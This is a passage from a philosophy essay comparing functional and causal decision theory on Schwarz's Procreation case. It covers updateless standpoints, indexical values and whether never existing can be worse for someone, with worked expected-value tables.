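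### Whose earlier standpoint

A defender can answer that nobody needs to have been able to make the commitment. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* describes updateless decision theory (UDT) as asking what you would have committed to "without the benefit of any observations you have made about the universe". On this view, it doesn't matter that the daughter had no chance to make the commitment. But somebody has to specify who is imagined to be making it and what that person knows.

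Whoever weighs the daughter's chance of existing has to be something like the daughter before her birth, who knows how fathers in this situation decide but not whether hers decided to have her. No one has ever been in that position. It can't be the daughter at an earlier age, because she already existed then and would have wanted to refrain, or her father, because he would have had his own misery to consider.

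People sympathetic to updateless theories have worried about how to specify the imagined standpoint. It has to include the rules of the problem but exclude the result, even if the agent learned the result first. Going back to an earlier stage of her life would remove too much, since her younger self knew much less, and few adults would want to be governed by the policies they favoured at the age of eight. If we instead give the imagined person an adult's knowledge, we have to explain why she shouldn't also know the result.

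FDT's verdict can depend on which standpoint the agent takes. In an earlier example, the daughter was at first 50% confident that her father followed FDT, and her existence raised this to two thirds. An FDT father was certain to do what FDT recommended, and any other father had a 50% chance of having a child. Suppose the miserable life is worth $250,000 and the happy one still $1,000,000.

| | Confidence of 1/2 that he followed FDT | Confidence of 2/3 that he followed FDT |
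|---|---|---|
| Output: have children | 3/4 × $250,000 = $187,500 | 5/6 × $250,000 = about $208,300 |
| Output: refrain | 1/4 × $1,000,000 = $250,000 | 1/6 × $1,000,000 = about $166,700 |
| Better output | Refrain | Have children |

The daughter should presumably use one half, because her extra confidence came from the fact she is setting aside. But it is hard to know what else she should set aside. She learned nearly everything she knows about her father, including whatever made her 50% confident, because she exists. If she sets all of that aside, she has no particular reason to think that he followed FDT, or to consider this man at all. She would then also have to consider fathers who have children only if FDT recommends *against* it, and her verdict would depend on how common she thought each kind of father was.

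In the hitchhiker case, it is obvious how far back to look. The traveller can ask what she wanted in the desert, when she knew about the driver's offer but not yet whether she would be rescued.

### Caring about other versions of oneself

Some participants in the 2023 debate thought that the two sides cared about different things. One commenter asked omnizoid to consider a gamble in which you receive $20 if a coin lands heads and pay $1 if it lands tails. The gamble is worth $9.50 on average. But someone who sees tails and then stops caring about what would have happened after heads will refuse to pay, so nobody who understands her will offer her the gamble. Another commenter suggested that FDT's followers behave as though they valued every copy of themselves equally, and CDT's followers as though they valued only the copy they find themselves to be.

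Heighn disagreed, because a decision theory takes an agent's values as given. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an FDT agent cooperates without caring about her twin. The commenter answered that this case is different, because in Bomb and the transparent-box case one version of the agent makes herself worse off so that other versions do better. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* describes a similar complaint about Bomb, which is that defenders sometimes say the person who burns is helping 999,999,999,999,999,999,999,999 other versions of herself, though nobody has any reason to think these versions exist.

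Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, partly agreed with the commenter. He said that UDT doesn't require an agent to value her copies equally, but does require her values to stay the same whatever she observes. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he puts indexical values first in a list of unsolved problems. These are values that concern *me*, *here* or *now*. They are not reflectively consistent, which means that an agent who has them and can change herself will want to get rid of them. In the coin gamble, for example, you would like the person who sees tails to pay until you see tails yourself, when you would rather keep the dollar. UDT avoids this conflict because its utility function evaluates whole worlds and doesn't refer to "me". But human beings do seem to have indexical values, and Wei Dai doesn't know what they should do about them.

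The daughter may be an exception to his argument. Before a coin flip, the gambler cares about both of the people she might become, so her values after the flip conflict with her earlier ones. The daughter's concern for her own actual life doesn't conflict with anything she wanted earlier, because she has always had it. She might well want to change how she will deal with future coin flips and drivers, but she has no earlier wish about her father's choice that she could honor now.

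A commenter made a related point about Heighn's claim that FDT beats CDT in Procreation\*. The commenter argued that because the daughter already exists, FDT can do better only if she should care how many possible branches of the world contain her, which is arguably a matter of preference. Heighn replied with the account of a procedure that runs once or twice. That account explains why FDT counts possible daughters, but it doesn't give an actual daughter a reason to care about them.

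Caring about other branches would not be enough to produce FDT's verdict either. Suppose the daughter badly wants to exist in as many branches as possible. If she follows CDT, she still won't have children, because having them here does not cause her father to have had her anywhere else. To reach FDT's verdict, she must also think that her choice settles what he did in those branches. The dispute is therefore about what depends on her choice as well as what she values, and proponents of CDT and FDT could agree completely about what she wants and still give her different advice.

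### Whether never existing is worse

So far, we have given never existing a value of zero and the miserable life a value above zero. Schwarz makes a similar assumption by stipulating that the daughter highly values existing, "even miserably existing". If N is the value of never existing and the father is still 99% reliable, having children is worth 0.99 × $100,000 + 0.01 × N, and refraining is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × N.

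| Value of never existing (N) | Output: have children | Output: refrain |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $99,000 | $10,000 |
| $50,000 | $99,500 | $59,500 |
| $100,000, the same as the miserable life | $100,000 | $109,000 |
| $1,000,000, the same as the happy life | $109,000 | $1,000,000 |

The two outputs are equally good when N is about $90,800. FDT therefore recommends having children only if never existing would be at least about $9,200 worse for the daughter than a miserable life. If never existing would be no worse, FDT agrees with CDT and recommends refraining, unless the father is perfectly reliable and never existing is exactly as bad as a miserable life.

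Philosophers disagree about whether never existing can be worse for someone than existing. Pummer, in *The Worseness of Nonexistence*, uses *Comparativism* for the view that it can, and lists R. M. Hare and Melinda Roberts among its supporters. Others, including Derek Parfit and John Broome, reject it and hold that one state of affairs can be better or worse for a person than another only if she exists in both.

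If they are right, N is undefined, not zero, and FDT cannot complete its sum for the daughter. She could get around this by comparing only the outcomes in which she exists. Having children would then be worth $100,000 and refraining $1,000,000, so she would refrain. The traveller's calculation would not change, because she exists whether or not the driver rescues her, and dying in the desert would deprive her of the rest of her life. A defender of FDT who rejects Comparativism could therefore tell the traveller to pay and the daughter to remain childless.

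A simple argument for Comparativism is that people with good lives have reason to be glad that they exist. Pummer reports Ralf Bader's reply that this is easily confused with having reason to be glad that they didn't die much earlier. The distinction matters for Schwarz's stipulation because FDT's verdict requires a miserable woman to prefer her misery to never having lived, which is different from the familiar case of wanting to stay alive despite being miserable.

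Pummer defends Comparativism with two cases. In the first, a being that barely qualifies as a person exists for one second before something destroys it. Had it survived, it would have been Lucy and had eighty good years. In the second, the being falls just short of being a person when it is destroyed, but it too would have become Lucy. If death is bad because it deprives people of good life, the first case is very bad for Lucy. According to Comparativism's opponents, the second is not bad for her at all, because she never exists. Yet the beings hardly differ, and we can make Lucy's loss in the first case as large as we like by lengthening the life she would have had, say to 1,080 years. Pummer finds it implausible that such a small difference could matter so much, though he acknowledges that not everyone agrees. One could also dispute his assumption that being a person depends on having enough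 of some property.

Pummer's argument would allow the daughter to say that never existing would have been worse for her, but it would not show that she should act on this now that she exists. If the argument fails, Schwarz can still keep his case, because utilities in decision theory represent what an agent prefers, and people can prefer things that are no better for them. The daughter may prefer existing, even miserably, to never existing. FDT then recommends that she have children if her father was reliable enough, while under CDT this preference gives her no reason to have them, because she already exists.
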